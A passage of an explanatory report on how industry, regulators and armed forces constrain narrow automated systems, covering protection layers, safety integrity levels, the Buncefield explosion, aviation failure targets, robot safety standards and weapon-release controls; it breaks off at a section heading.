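# How organisations constrain automated systems, and whether narrow automation causes unintended harm

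## What narrow automation is, and what it means to constrain it

Automation means giving a machine or program a job that a person used to do. The US Federal Aviation Administration uses roughly this definition in *Automation* (2003), a chapter of its design standard. It covers thermostats, autopilots, payroll software, and the controllers that open and close valves in a chemical plant. Most of these are narrow. A narrow automated system carries out one defined kind of task, and the people who deploy it fix the inputs it receives and the actions it can take. An autopilot, for example, can hold a course and an altitude, but it can't take on an unrelated job such as bookkeeping when someone asks it to.

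Airlines, factories, markets and armed forces run many narrow automated systems within limits they set, and the systems mostly work. Simple automated systems have also caused deaths, large financial losses and demands for debts that people did not owe. Explaining both facts requires careful wording, because "autonomous", "safe" and "failure" each blur distinctions that matter here.

### Capability, authority and damage

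Someone who calls a system "autonomous" or "powerful" may mean that it is very capable, that it is allowed to do a lot without approval, or that its outputs can cause a lot of damage. A system can have any one of these properties without the others.

An AI agent is a program that uses an AI model to plan and take actions towards a goal. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which a designer intends an agent to operate without its user. The paper describes one example agent answering one request at five levels of autonomy, with its abilities held constant, so on this account a designer chooses an agent's autonomy separately from its capability. The two are still confused. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a review of the field, finds that most evaluations of agents' autonomy rely on tests of capability.

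*Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes two AI systems that are allowed to do less than they can at ExxonMobil, the oil company where the authors work. One finds and repairs gaps in sensor data from drilling. It could carry out the whole repair from a single request, but a person must approve the consequential steps because an unchecked repair can corrupt data that other systems use. The other system helps engineers who review about 20,000 field reports a year. It could carry out tasks under supervision, but the company lets it only advise because nobody can undo a wrong choice of equipment once it is down a well. The company's own staff picked these two cases, and the paper leaves evaluation of the scheme to future work. They still show that a firm can hold a system below its capability and can have ordinary business reasons for doing so.

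Conversely, Zheng and colleagues point out that a less capable system may get more freedom within a tightly limited scope. A thermostat, for example, can do very little, but nobody approves its decisions.

The damage an automated system can do depends on what its outputs affect and whether anyone can reverse them. A programmer can restore the old version of source code from a repository's record after an AI agent edits it, but there is no such record for undoing the commands an agent sends to a chemical process. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, makes a related distinction between capability and power, and defines power as the ability to modify one's environment. It argues that greater capability need not bring greater power, and that organisations can intervene to keep it from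 doing so.

### Where the person stands

Automation also comes in stages. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the functions a machine can take over into four: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and implementing the action. Each can be anywhere from fully manual to fully automatic, and one system can mix levels. A speed camera, for example, acquires information by measuring a car's speed and photographing its plate. Software analyses that information by comparing the speed with the limit and looking up the owner. A person or a machine then decides whether to issue a fine, and a person or a machine sends it. A police force might automate everything except the decision to fine, or automate that too, so calling the system "automated" is useful only if one specifies which stages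 are automated.

Two common arrangements keep a person involved in the later stages. With a human in the loop, the system cannot act until a person approves the action. With a human on the loop, it acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. A MITRE paper on aviation automation reports an older version of this distinction, from Endsley and Kiris (1995), in which the human either must concur or can only veto. The difference matters most when the operator does nothing, perhaps because they are distracted or asleep. A system with a human in the loop then takes no action, while one with a human on the loop carries on.

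The in-the-loop arrangement has drawbacks, even though it looks like the safe choice. Narayanan and Kapoor regard it as an extreme form of oversight, because having a person approve every action loses much of the benefit of automation. They argue that either the approver stops checking properly, or the organisation loses to a less careful competitor. People also tend to accept what an automated system says or does even when other evidence shows it is wrong. Because of this tendency, called automation bias, even a system with no power to act can do harm through the people it advises.

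### Four kinds of constraint

In this report, a constraint is anything an organisation does that limits what an automated system can do. The organisation may be the one that runs the system, or an outside court or regulator. There are four kinds of constraint.

Engineering limits are physical or built into software. The UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), in its guidance *Control systems*, distinguishes equipment that keeps a plant within its normal operating range from equipment that protects the plant if it leaves that range. A trip detects that a reading has passed a set point and brings the plant to a safe state. An interlock blocks control actions that might start a hazard, whether they come from an operator or the control system. Software has similar limits, such as the security principle of least privilege, which gives a program only the access its task needs.

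Rules and approvals determine who may use a system, for what, and with whose permission. In ExxonMobil's procedure, for example, reviewers assess the risk of a system at a proposed level of authority, move down a level if they find the risk unacceptable, and send the system back for redesign if it is too risky even under full human control. Limits on reach and authority can vary separately. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) treats the data and systems that an agent may access as one design decision and the amount of human involvement as another. It describes low autonomy in high-stakes work as often a deliberate choice rather than a shortcoming.

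Supervision covers people watching a system while it runs and auditing it before or afterwards. Markets, courts and regulators impose penalties such as lost customers, damages or a revoked licence. These penalties fall on the organisation, so they limit the machine only to the extent that managers foresee them and act.

A trip needs maintenance but no one's attention at the moment of danger, while a rule works only if people follow it. Because safeguards depend on different things, organisations stack them in what engineers call protection layers, each of which should stop a hazard on its own if the ones before it fail. If two layers each fail once in a hundred demands, and fail independently, both fail together once in ten thousand. But independence is a strong assumption, because a single fault can disable several safeguards at once. This is called a common-cause failure, and HSE lists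 shared power supplies, wiring routes, maintenance procedures and staff as places to look for it.

Constraints can also conflict. Nancy Leveson, an engineer who studies accidents in complex systems, gives the example of automatic train doors in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011). The doors must not open unless the train has stopped at a platform, but they must open anywhere in an emergency. Both constraints are sensible, but no door can satisfy both without another rule about which takes priority, so adding constraints does not always make a system safer.

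### Three routes to unintended harm

Unintended harm is damage that the people who built or deployed a system did not aim at, whether or not anything malfunctioned. An accident is a sudden event that causes such harm. Leveson defines an accident more broadly, as any unplanned and unacceptable loss. This report uses the narrower sense to distinguish accidents from harm from automated systems that builds up over months or years without any identifiable event.

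The most familiar route to unintended harm is malfunction. A sensor sticks, a valve jams, or a circuit burns out. Engineers measure this risk as reliability, the probability that a component does what its specification requires over a given time and under given conditions. A specification is a statement of what a system is supposed to do, and people build and test the system against it. "Failure" is therefore relative to the specification. In Leveson's example, a driver who brakes too late and hits the car in front has not suffered a brake failure, because nobody designed the brakes to stop a car in that distance.

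Harm can also occur when every part works but the specification or the data is wrong. The casebook *What Went Wrong?* describes a plant that drew water for firefighting from a supply with a low-pressure alarm. Someone shut off the supply by mistake, but the alarm didn't sound because the water trapped in the pipe stayed under pressure. The alarm measured pressure correctly, as specified, but the designers had needed to know whether water was available. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a similar problem with data. Developers at the health-records company Epic built a tool to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, and trained it on records that included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics to treat sepsis. The tool looked accurate in internal tests but then missed two thirds of cases in hospitals.

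Accidents can also happen when each part of a system works as intended. NASA's Mars Polar Lander had sensors in its legs to detect touchdown. The sensors produced spurious signals when the legs unfolded during descent, which was normal and expected. The software treated a leg signal as touchdown, as its specification required, and shut off the engines while the craft was still in the air. Leveson calls this a component interaction accident. She puts the loss of a British chemical reactor in the same class. Nobody had told the programmers that the water valve had to open before the catalyst valve, so they assumed the order didn't matter.

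Two properties make bad combinations likelier and worse. Interactive complexity means that the parts of a system affect one another in ways that designers and operators did not foresee. Tight coupling means that one step follows another so quickly or rigidly that there is little time to intervene. The lander had both. (The terms belong to normal accident theory, which holds that accidents in some complex systems are inevitable, and whose definitions Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009), in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, find too narrow and in places ambiguous.)

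A wrong specification and a bad combination can be hard to tell apart. One more line in the lander's software requirements, to ignore the leg sensors above forty metres, would have saved the craft, and Leveson discusses the case under both headings. A workable test is whether an engineer could have found the fault by checking one component against its own job. An engineer could have found the water alarm's fault this way, but the lander's fault appeared only when someone considered the legs and the engine software together.

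Harm without any malfunction may be common. Leveson traces nearly all serious accidents involving software over the previous twenty years to flawed requirements rather than coding errors. That is one expert's reading of the cases, but it has some support. Robyn Lutz examined 387 software errors from testing of the Voyager and Galileo spacecraft and found that the hazardous ones came mostly from requirements that did not match what the craft needed and from misunderstandings about how the software interacted with the rest of the system. Testers caught these errors, on only two projects, so they show where dangerous faults arise but not how often they get through. HSE's booklet *Out of control* (2003), which analyses incidents in industrial control systems, also names inadequate specification as the main cause.

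### Four cases

| System | Capability | Action without approval | Damage when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Compares one reading with one setting | Switches heating on and off all day | Usually slight |
| Heat-seeking missile | Follows a source of heat | Steers and detonates once a person has fired it | Deaths, beyond recall |
| Benefits-calculation program | Applies a formula to records | Ranges from proposing a figure to sending a demand | Modest per error, large across many people |
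| General-purpose AI agent | Many kinds of task, on request | Whatever its deployer allows | Depends on the tools and accounts it can reach |

A thermostat is a simple example of how the damage a device can do depends on what it controls. If the same switch controlled the heating of a tank of reactive chemicals, a stuck sensor could start a fire, even though the switch's capability and authority would be the same.

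The missile is narrow as well, because it has one task and no other powers. US weapons policy would class it as semi-autonomous because a person chooses the target and fires, according to the definition set out in Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026). After launch, there may be no human in the loop or on the loop. The missile can then follow a decoy flare, or the engine of the wrong aircraft, while working as built.

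The benefits program does harm by repeating the same error. A wrong formula harms everyone it applies to, while a clerk who misreads the rules harms only the people in their own caseload. No single letter is an accident in the sense above, but the total harm can still be very large.

A general-purpose AI agent falls outside the definition because it can carry out a range of tasks. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) begins its scale of autonomy with a system that can carry out a single automated task, followed by one that can carry out a range of them. Narrow systems belong at the first of these levels. A general-purpose agent takes a goal in ordinary language and works out which tasks it involves. Its deployers therefore cannot list those tasks in advance, or rely on testing and limits that depend on such a list. Neither intelligence nor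 supervision decides whether a system is narrow, so a general-purpose agent that needs approval for every action is still general-purpose. Some cases are less clear. If a company gives a general model only invoices to read and a single field to fill in, the deployed system is narrow for most practical purposes.

### The two claims

One argument is that organisations limit automation because losing control of it harms them. Narayanan and Kapoor apply this to AI, drawing on how organisations adopt technology in general. They argue that a system has to perform reliably where mistakes do little harm before anyone trusts it with consequential work, and that poorly controlled systems make too many errors to be good business. When a task requires faster reactions than people have, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers build narrow tools for it and keep people in charge of the overall system.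 The argument assumes that losing control does serious harm, that the harm falls on whoever sets the limits, and that they foresee it. The second assumption is the weakest, which Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge by listing industries, from steamboats to meatpacking, in which companies let others bear the harm from poor safety until regulators stopped them. Their essay also doesn't cover military AI.

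The other claim is that narrow systems can cause large harm despite those bounds. This can happen without a system running out of control, if its permitted actions have serious consequences and the safeguards miss a mistake about when to take them. The safeguards may miss it because the same people wrote the specification and the limits, and made the same error in both.

Organisations can keep automation bounded and the bounded systems can still cause disasters, as the Mars Polar Lander shows. Its software had one job and no way to exceed it. Shutting down the engines was within its authority, and that authority was necessary because a lander has to stop its engines at some point. The software stayed within its bounds, and the craft was still lost. Organisations that bound their automation may therefore put the bounds in the wrong place. Such disasters don't show that bounds are useless,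 however, because accidents that a trip or an interlock prevented leave little trace.

So different evidence would count against each claim. The claim about bounds would be weaker if organisations kept widening their systems' powers after large losses, or took care only when they would bear the losses themselves. The claim about harm would be weaker if the large losses came mainly from systems that had exceeded their limits, or if they were too few or too small to matter relative to the amount of automation in use.

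## How industry keeps automated systems within limits

Process plants have combined these constraints for decades, and their engineers have a method for working out how much each safeguard contributes. This method belongs to functional safety, the part of plant safety that depends on control and protection systems working when needed. In a simple example, a pipeline fills a petrol storage tank. If nothing stops the flow, the tank overflows and the vapour may explode.

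### From hazard analysis to containment

Engineers start with a hazard analysis. A team goes through the design pipe by pipe and asks what would happen if the flow were too high, too low, absent or reversed. For each departure from the intended flow, the team lists causes and consequences and estimates how often it would occur. In HSE's account, engineers then compare the risk with a level they consider tolerable, and the safeguards have to reduce it to that level. Removing the hazard takes priority over adding safeguards, for instance by storing less fuel, because any safeguard can fail.

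An ordinary control system reads the level in the tank and adjusts the valves to keep it in the normal range. HSE does not let a company claim a failure rate below one per 100,000 hours, or about one every eleven years, for such a system unless the company has built it to the standard of a safety system.

If the level rises past a set point, an alarm sounds and an operator has to notice it, understand it and act. Operators typically fail to do this 1 time in 10, according to HSE, even in a well-designed system. A company can claim a failure rate of 1 in 100 only if it has taken exceptional care over the alarms, instructions and training, and keeps checking them. A single upset can set off a flood of alarms, so HSE tells plants to rank them and to have no alarm for anything that doesn't need an operator's attention.

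The trip, or automatic shutdown system, closes the inlet valve if the level passes a higher limit. It should have its own sensor, logic and valve, to avoid common-cause failures with the ordinary controls. Closing a valve is fairly simple, but HSE warns that protection that has to keep running, such as pumping in coolant, is more exposed to common-cause failures because it depends heavily on power and other supplies.

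A wall called a bund surrounds the tank to hold spilled liquid. It needs no sensor or software, but it only limits the damage after an overflow and can't contain vapour.

### Safety integrity levels

Because a trip is idle nearly all the time, it can be broken for months before anyone finds out. Engineers therefore measure it by its probability of failure on demand, the chance that it won't work when the plant needs it. Two international standards, IEC 61508 for electronic safety systems in general and IEC 61511 for process plants, sort safety functions into bands of this probability called safety integrity levels (SILs). For functions in constant or frequent use, the bands are rates of dangerous failure per hour instead.

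| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

An engineer can choose a level using a chart like the one in Engineers Ireland's *Safety integrity levels*. The engineer rates how severe the harm would be, how often people are exposed to it, whether they could get out of the way, and how likely the event is. The result can be no safety requirement, one of the four levels, or a finding that a single electronic system would not be enough.

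The safety integrity level (SIL) applies to the whole function, including the sensor, the logic, the valve and any power they need. A company can buy a switch with a SIL certificate and still have a trip that falls short of the required level, often because technicians test it too rarely. If hidden faults occur at a rate λ and technicians test the device every T years, a fault goes undetected for half the interval on average, so the probability of failure on demand is about λT/2. For a switch that fails once in 50 years on average, yearly testing gives a probability of 0.02 × 1 / 2, or 1 in 100. With a test every five years, the same switch fails on about 1 demand in 20. The formula assumes that the test finds the fault and that the technician leaves the switch in working order.

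### What a shared sensor does to the numbers

Suppose the tank's level control fails 0.1 times a year, which is close to the best rate HSE allows for an ordinary control system. The alarm and operator fail on 1 demand in 10, and the trip fails on 1 in 100. If the layers fail independently, the expected rate of overflow is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 a year,

or once in 10,000 years.

Now suppose that the alarm and the trip read the level from the same sensor, which fails on 1 demand in 100, on top of the failures already counted. When the sensor is dead, neither safeguard works. When it is alive, both fail together one time in a thousand, as before. The rate becomes

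0.1 × (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.1 × 0.01) ≈ 0.0011 a year,

or about once in 900 years, which is eleven times as often.

The sensor now accounts for about nine tenths of the risk, so making the rest of the trip ten times more reliable would only reduce the rate from 0.0011 to 0.0010. Giving the trip its own sensor would restore most of the lost protection, which is why engineers work so hard to keep layers separate.

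Layers of protection may share weaknesses that are harder to spot than a shared sensor because they don't appear on the drawings. For example, the same maintenance contractor may work on several layers and misunderstand how a part works.

### Buncefield

That happened at the Buncefield fuel depot in Hemel Hempstead, north-west of London, which exploded on 11 December 2005. The official account of the causes is *Buncefield*, by the COMAH Competent Authority, the two British regulators that jointly oversee major accident hazards.

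Tank 912 could hold six million litres of petrol. A gauge measured the level, displayed it in the control room and triggered three alarms at successive heights. An independent switch, set above the alarms, was supposed to close the pipeline valves automatically. A pipeline began filling the tank on the evening of 10 December. At 3:05 the next morning the gauge stuck, so the display showed a constant level while the tank kept filling, and none of the three alarms could sound. The switch didn't work either. Petrol began spilling from the roof vents at about 5:37, and a cloud of vapour spread to about 360 metres across. At 6:01 someone pressed the fire alarm, which started a water pump, and a spark from the pump probably ignited the cloud. The explosion injured more than 40 people and the fire burned for five days. Nobody died, but it was early on a Sunday and the adjacent industrial estate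 was fairly quiet.

The switch failed because a padlock was missing from its test lever. Technicians moved the lever to test the switch and had to return it to the horizontal afterwards. Without the padlock to hold it there, the lever could drop below the horizontal, which disabled the switch in a high-level installation. The lever could move that far because the manufacturer also sold the switch for detecting low levels. The manufacturer didn't explain what the padlock was for, and the contractor's staff apparently thought it was there to prevent tampering and left it off. According to the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, the early-1980s switches that the depot had replaced had no test function.

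The gauge had stuck 14 times since the end of August. Supervisors sometimes freed it themselves and sometimes called in the contractor, which had also installed the switch, but nobody found out why it kept sticking. Fourteen times in about 100 days is about 50 a year, compared with 0.1 control failures a year in the example above. A trip designed for rare demands can't make up for a control system that fails about once a week. If nobody had caught any of those faults, even a working switch that failed on 1 demand in 100 would have let the tank overflow about once every two years. Staff evidently did notice the earlier faults, so overflows would have been less frequent than that.

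Supervisors also routinely relied on the alarms to know when to stop filling, so the alarms were no longer a separate backup to the normal means of control. One stuck gauge therefore disabled both. The tank took another two and a half hours to overflow, so this was not a case of tight coupling. But the control room had only one screen for the gauges, and the window for Tank 912 was at or near the back of a stack of windows. Several supervisors also didn't know that nobody had ever connected the emergency stop button shown on the screen.

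The bund walls also failed to contain the fuel and firefighting water, which leaked through joints that had no fire-resistant seals and reached the groundwater. Staff had seen some of these joints leak before the accident.

The manufacturer later added a pin that stops the lever from dropping below the horizontal. This engineering limit replaced the rule about the padlock, which people had to remember to follow.

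### Why firms pay for safeguards

The Buncefield explosion did more than $1.6 billion of damage, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *Buncefield Report Faults PSM Failures* (2011). HSE's *Buncefield response* records that the courts convicted five companies, which had to pay a total of almost £10 million in fines and costs. That is about one per cent of the damage. The courts fined the switch's manufacturer and the maintenance contractor £1,000 each.

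In the worked example, if an overflow costs £1 billion, a rate of 0.0001 a year means an expected loss of £100,000 a year, and a rate of 0.0011 means £1.1 million. A separate sensor is therefore worth up to £1 million a year to a firm that bears the whole loss. A £10 million penalty adds only £11,000 a year to the expected loss at the higher rate, so fines of this size matter much less than the loss itself.

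Civil liability determines how much of the loss a firm bears. In 2009 the High Court in London held Total, the oil company that ran the Buncefield site day to day, liable for the damage there. Insurance then spreads the cost, which weakens the firm's incentive to prevent accidents unless the insurer inspects the plant or charges more for a dangerous one. Licensing can stop a firm from doing business even if it has had no accident. For example, an airline can't carry passengers in an uncertified aircraft.

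Companies install safeguards partly to avoid downtime, since an explosion would close the plant. But avoiding downtime is also a reason to override safeguards, because every automatic shutdown stops the plant too, even when it is a false alarm. At Buncefield, staff understood that two of the three incoming pipelines took priority, because slowing them might mean a financial penalty for the operator.

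None of these incentives works unless the people in charge know how much danger there is. The operations manager didn't know how often the gauge had stuck. The company legally responsible for the site had no employees. Its board met twice a year and never scrutinised the safety report a contractor had written for it. Auditors had checked that safety procedures existed but not that anyone followed them. The sentencing judge attributed the failings mainly to slackness, inefficiency and complacency, and noted that the prosecution had put little emphasis on cost-cutting. This is evidence against the assumption that firms foresee the harm they would suffer, but one disaster can't show how often they do. The injury figures later in this report are a better guide.

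### A billion flight hours

A tank is safe with its valve shut, but an airliner in flight has no equivalent safe state, so its critical systems have to keep working after something breaks.

Certification guidance in the United States and Europe sets a numerical target for large airliners. Any failure condition that would be catastrophic, typically a crash that kills most of the people aboard, should occur less than once in a billion flight hours on average. The number comes from a rough budget. Regulators started from a historical rate of about one serious accident per million flight hours and attributed a tenth of those to aircraft systems. They then assumed that an aircraft has about a hundred possible catastrophic failure conditions, and divided the allowance equally among them:

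10⁻⁶ × 0.1 / 100 = 10⁻⁹ an hour.

The target applies to each failure condition, and the allowance for all the systems on one aircraft combined is a hundred times larger. HSE notes that IEC 61508 has the same limit, so nobody may claim a rate below 10⁻⁹ dangerous failures an hour for a system in continuous use.

Engineers cannot directly test whether a system meets a target of one failure per billion hours. To be 95% confident that it does, they would need about three billion hours of operation without a failure, which would take a thousand aircraft flying day and night more than 340 years.

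Manufacturers instead calculate the rate from parts that fail often enough to measure. Suppose an aircraft needs one working control channel and has two, each of which fails once in 100,000 hours. On a one-hour flight that starts with both working, the chance that both fail is 10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵, or 10⁻¹⁰, which meets the target. On a ten-hour flight, each channel's chance of failing rises to 10⁻⁴, so the chance that both fail is 10⁻⁸, or 10⁻⁹ per hour, which only just meets the target.

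As with the tank, the result depends on the two channels failing independently. If one channel failure in a thousand has a cause that also disables the other channel, shared causes alone would make both fail at a rate of 10⁻⁵ × 10⁻³, or 10⁻⁸ an hour, which is ten times the target. Engineers therefore look for shared causes, such as a burst engine whose fragments could cut both sets of cables. Design rules also require that no single failure, however unlikely, can cause a catastrophe. Even so, the Boeing 737 MAX, which a later section covers, went into service with a system that could push the nose down based on a reading from one sensor.

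So the billion-hour figure comes from an argument, and a mistake in that argument can make the figure wrong by a large factor without any test revealing the error.

Redundancy works badly for software, because software doesn't wear out. Valves fail at unpredictable times, so when one fails a second will probably still be working, but a faulty program fails whenever it meets the conditions that trigger the fault, and a second copy fails at the same moment. Having different teams write separate versions helps less than one might hope. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 independently written versions of one program through a million tests and found that the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their faults had been independent.

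Aviation rules and IEC 61508 both regulate how developers work. The worse the consequences of a fault, the more reviews and tests developers must carry out, and the more strictly they must trace each requirement through to the code. A label such as "SIL 3 software" therefore describes how developers built the software, not a measured failure rate of 1 in 1,000.

This rigour may work against coding errors, since Leveson traced nearly all serious software accidents to flawed requirements rather than coding mistakes. But software that correctly follows a flawed requirement can still pass every check, as the Mars Polar Lander's software did.

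### Robots and the people near them

Industrial robots can have a simpler safeguard than aircraft, because a factory can keep people away from them. Factories traditionally use a fence with an interlocked gate, and opening the gate stops the robot. The robot doesn't need to detect people, and a fault in its program can't hurt anyone outside the fence.

ISO 10218 is the international standard for industrial robot safety. Part 1 is for robot manufacturers, and Part 2 is for the integrators who build robots into production lines. ISO's *Robotics* (2025), the current Part 1, treats the robot as an incomplete machine because much of the danger depends on what the integrator adds. For example, a slow, weak arm may be harmless with a rubber gripper but dangerous with a blade.

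The 2025 revision covers robots that share space with people in more detail. It incorporates a separate specification for such work, according to Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content*. It also divides robots into two classes with different functional safety requirements and adds a test of the maximum force robots in one class can exert, according to ANSI's *ISO 10218-1:2025*. ELE Times' *The Revised Industrial Robot Safety Standard* reports that the ISO working group discourages the word "cobot" on the grounds that only an application can be collaborative, not a robot.

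If a robot has no fence, an integrator can limit its force so that contact doesn't injure anyone, or make it stop before a person reaches it. The second method requires calculating a minimum distance. Suppose a person walks towards the robot at 1.6 metres a second while the arm moves towards them at 1 metre a second. The system takes 0.1 seconds to react, and the arm takes another 0.3 seconds to stop, during which it travels 0.15 metres. In total the person covers 0.64 metres and the arm covers 0.25, so the robot must start to react when they are at least 0.89 metres apart, plus a margin for sensor error and an outstretched hand. The person's safety then depends on a sensor, a program and brakes, all of which need a safety integrity level or its equivalent. This is still easier to achieve than in an aircraft, because a robot that detects a fault in itself can stop.

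The methods in ISO 10218-1 suit a workplace where an employer controls who comes near the robot and can train those people. The standard doesn't cover military, medical or household robots, or service robots in places open to the public.

### Learned components and the EU Machinery Regulation

Functional safety is hardest to apply to components that engineers train instead of program. Suppose a factory replaces the robot's distance sensor with a camera and a machine-learning model that recognises people. The requirement "stop when a person is within a metre" is clear, but nobody can write down which patterns of pixels count as a person. The engineers train the model on examples instead, so the specification is missing a definition that safety depends on.

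Testing can provide some evidence that a detector is reliable. If it misses nobody in about 3,000 independent trials, engineers can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 1 person in 1,000 under those conditions. But successive video frames are not independent trials, and the result is weak evidence that the detector will notice a worker crouching behind a pallet if the trials included nobody in that position.

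A common solution is to let the learned component run the machine and add a conventional device that shuts it down at a fixed limit. For example, a model can set the machine's speed, while a simple device cuts the power if the speed goes above the limit. This works when the danger depends on something easy to measure, such as speed, pressure or distance, but not when the learned component is itself the safeguard.

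The European Union's Machinery Regulation, which replaces the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027, requires manufacturers first to eliminate hazards or minimise them by design, then to add protective measures, and then to warn users about the remaining risks. Manufacturers can assess compliance themselves for most machinery, but an outside body must assess safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". The Regulation doesn't define "self-evolving", and the certification company Intertek (2025) says this leaves unclear whether the rule covers a model that stops learning before it is installed. Most models in use stop learning before installation, so the rule could apply to nearly all learned safety components or to very few.

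Under a July 2026 EU regulation known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, most of the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems will no longer apply directly to machinery (Council of the EU, 2026). The European Commission must instead write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* criticises the change because AI increasingly performs functions that mechanical safeguards used to perform. The AI Act's own rules for AI in other regulated products now start on the same date, but the Machinery Regulation will apply for about a year and a half without its specific AI requirements. Its general safety requirements will still hold, as the French occupational-safety body EUROGIP notes in *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, although manufacturers do not yet have a harmonised machinery standard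 for meeting them with AI.

Other standards were still being prepared when officials and industry met in April 2026. The minutes of the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026) record a review of about 670 existing standards against the new Regulation. Manufacturers wanted a delay to the Regulation's cybersecurity provisions, but the Commission did not foresee one. CEMA's *Joint industry Position on cybersecurity provisions in the Machinery Regulation* (2026), a lobbying document from the agricultural machinery industry, estimates the cost of duplicated requirements at €5 million for certain manufacturers.

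At the same meeting, France objected that the draft revision of ISO 12100, the general standard for assessing machine risks, would allow alternatives where guards are impractical, while the Regulation requires physical barriers. Some participants argued that guards should not be the only way to comply, and others defended the Regulation's stricter approach. The participants agreed only that the draft needed more work.

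## How armed forces keep authority over automated weapons

ISO 10218 doesn't cover military robots, and most of the methods that make a factory safe wouldn't suit them. An anti-aircraft missile has to fly where other aircraft fly and destroy one of them. Switching it off can also be unsafe, because an enemy may then get through. Armed forces therefore limit their weapons mainly by controlling when they may fire and what they may fire at.

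Militaries limit automated weapons mostly for different reasons than businesses limit automation. A military has no customers to lose and seldom pays damages for what its weapons do in war. Some of its limits are still stricter than any in industry.

### Limits on when a weapon may fire

Rules of engagement are orders about when forces may fire any weapon, from rifles to missile batteries, at whom and with whose permission. Air defence units also work under a weapons control status, which a commander can change as the threat changes. Under "weapons hold", US crews fire only in self-defence or on a direct order. Under "weapons tight", they fire only at targets they have positively identified as hostile. Under "weapons free", they may fire at anything they have not identified as friendly.

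The choice between weapons tight and weapons free matters most for unidentified aircraft. Suppose 100 aircraft pass over a battery, 95 of them friendly, and a friendly aircraft fails to answer the battery's electronic identification signal 2% of the time. Under weapons free, the crew fires at all 5 enemy aircraft and about 2 friendly ones. Under weapons tight, if the crew positively identifies 3 of the 5 enemies and mistakes 1 friendly aircraft in 1,000 for an enemy, it fires at 3 enemies and almost never at a friendly aircraft, but 2 enemies get through. If only 1 of the 100 aircraft were hostile, the crew under weapons free would fire at about two friendly aircraft for every enemy, so a commander whose own side controls the sky has good reason to keep the status tight.

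Many air defence systems also let the crew choose how much the system does. In a manual mode, the operator picks each target and fires. In a semi-automatic mode, the system proposes targets and the operator approves each shot, so there is a human in the loop. In an automatic mode, the system fires at anything that meets its criteria, and the operator can only stop it. The US Patriot and Aegis systems, covered in a later section, have modes like these. The mode and the control status are separate limits, but they interact. An automatic system with weapons-free criteria will fire at any unidentified aircraft unless someone stops it in time.

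Commanders can also restrict a weapon to one area, period or type of target. The Harpy, an Israeli drone that Just Security dates to the early 1990s, destroys enemy radars by homing in on their signals. It won't attack a lorry, but it can't identify anyone standing next to the radar. Time limits matter because a commander's knowledge of an area goes out of date. A drone flying at 30 metres a second travels 600 metres in 20 seconds, and an operator can often see what lies within that distance. In half an hour the drone travels 54 kilometres, and the operator may have little idea what it will meet.

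### Locks on nuclear weapons

Nuclear weapons have the strictest limits, because a single unauthorised use could start a nuclear war. Under the US two-person rule, nobody may be alone with a nuclear weapon, and each of the two must know the procedure well enough to notice if the other does something wrong. To launch a Minuteman missile, two officers in an underground control centre must turn switches at the same time, and the switches are too far apart for one person to turn alone. Normally a crew in a second control centre must do the same.

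Coded locks, known as permissive action links, add a technical safeguard to this rule. A weapon fitted with one won't arm without a code, which its guards don't have. The United States began fitting the locks in the early 1960s, starting with weapons in Europe, where officials worried that allied troops or a rogue officer might seize a weapon.

Commanders want a nuclear weapon to fire whenever its use is authorised and at no other time, but a lock that helps prevent an unauthorised launch may also block or delay an authorised one. Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer, said that the Air Force's Strategic Air Command kept the missiles' codes set to eight zeros until 1977 so that nothing would delay a launch. The Air Force has denied this. If Blair was right, for years the missiles had locks that would not have stopped anyone who knew about the zeros.

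### Why commanders want limits

Ruben Gallego, a US senator and former Marine, made a military case for limits in a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth on 12 June 2026 (Office of Senator Gallego, 2026). The letter warns that hastily fielded autonomous weapons could kill American troops or their allies. They could also kill civilians in a country that hosts US forces, which might then close its bases or airspace to US forces. An enemy could exploit this by tricking a weapon into causing such an incident, a problem that industrial safety engineers rarely face.

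Limits also help governments control escalation. If an automated battery shoots down a neutral country's aircraft, it can start a fight that neither government wanted. This makes weapons hold useful near a tense border, even though it gives an attacker the first shot.

Responsibility is harder to assign when a weapon acts long after launch. Just Security gives the example of a brigade that launches a drone swarm at a formation of enemy tanks 20 minutes after reconnaissance aircraft spotted it. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover. If the drones break the laws of war while hunting the tanks one by one, it is unclear whether the commander who approved the original attack is responsible.

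These reasons differ in who suffers when the limits fail. Friendly fire kills members of the force that sets the limits, so commanders have a strong incentive to prevent it. When foreign civilians are hurt, most of the harm falls on people who have no say in the limits, though Gallego's point about bases is in effect that the United States would suffer some of the harm too.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

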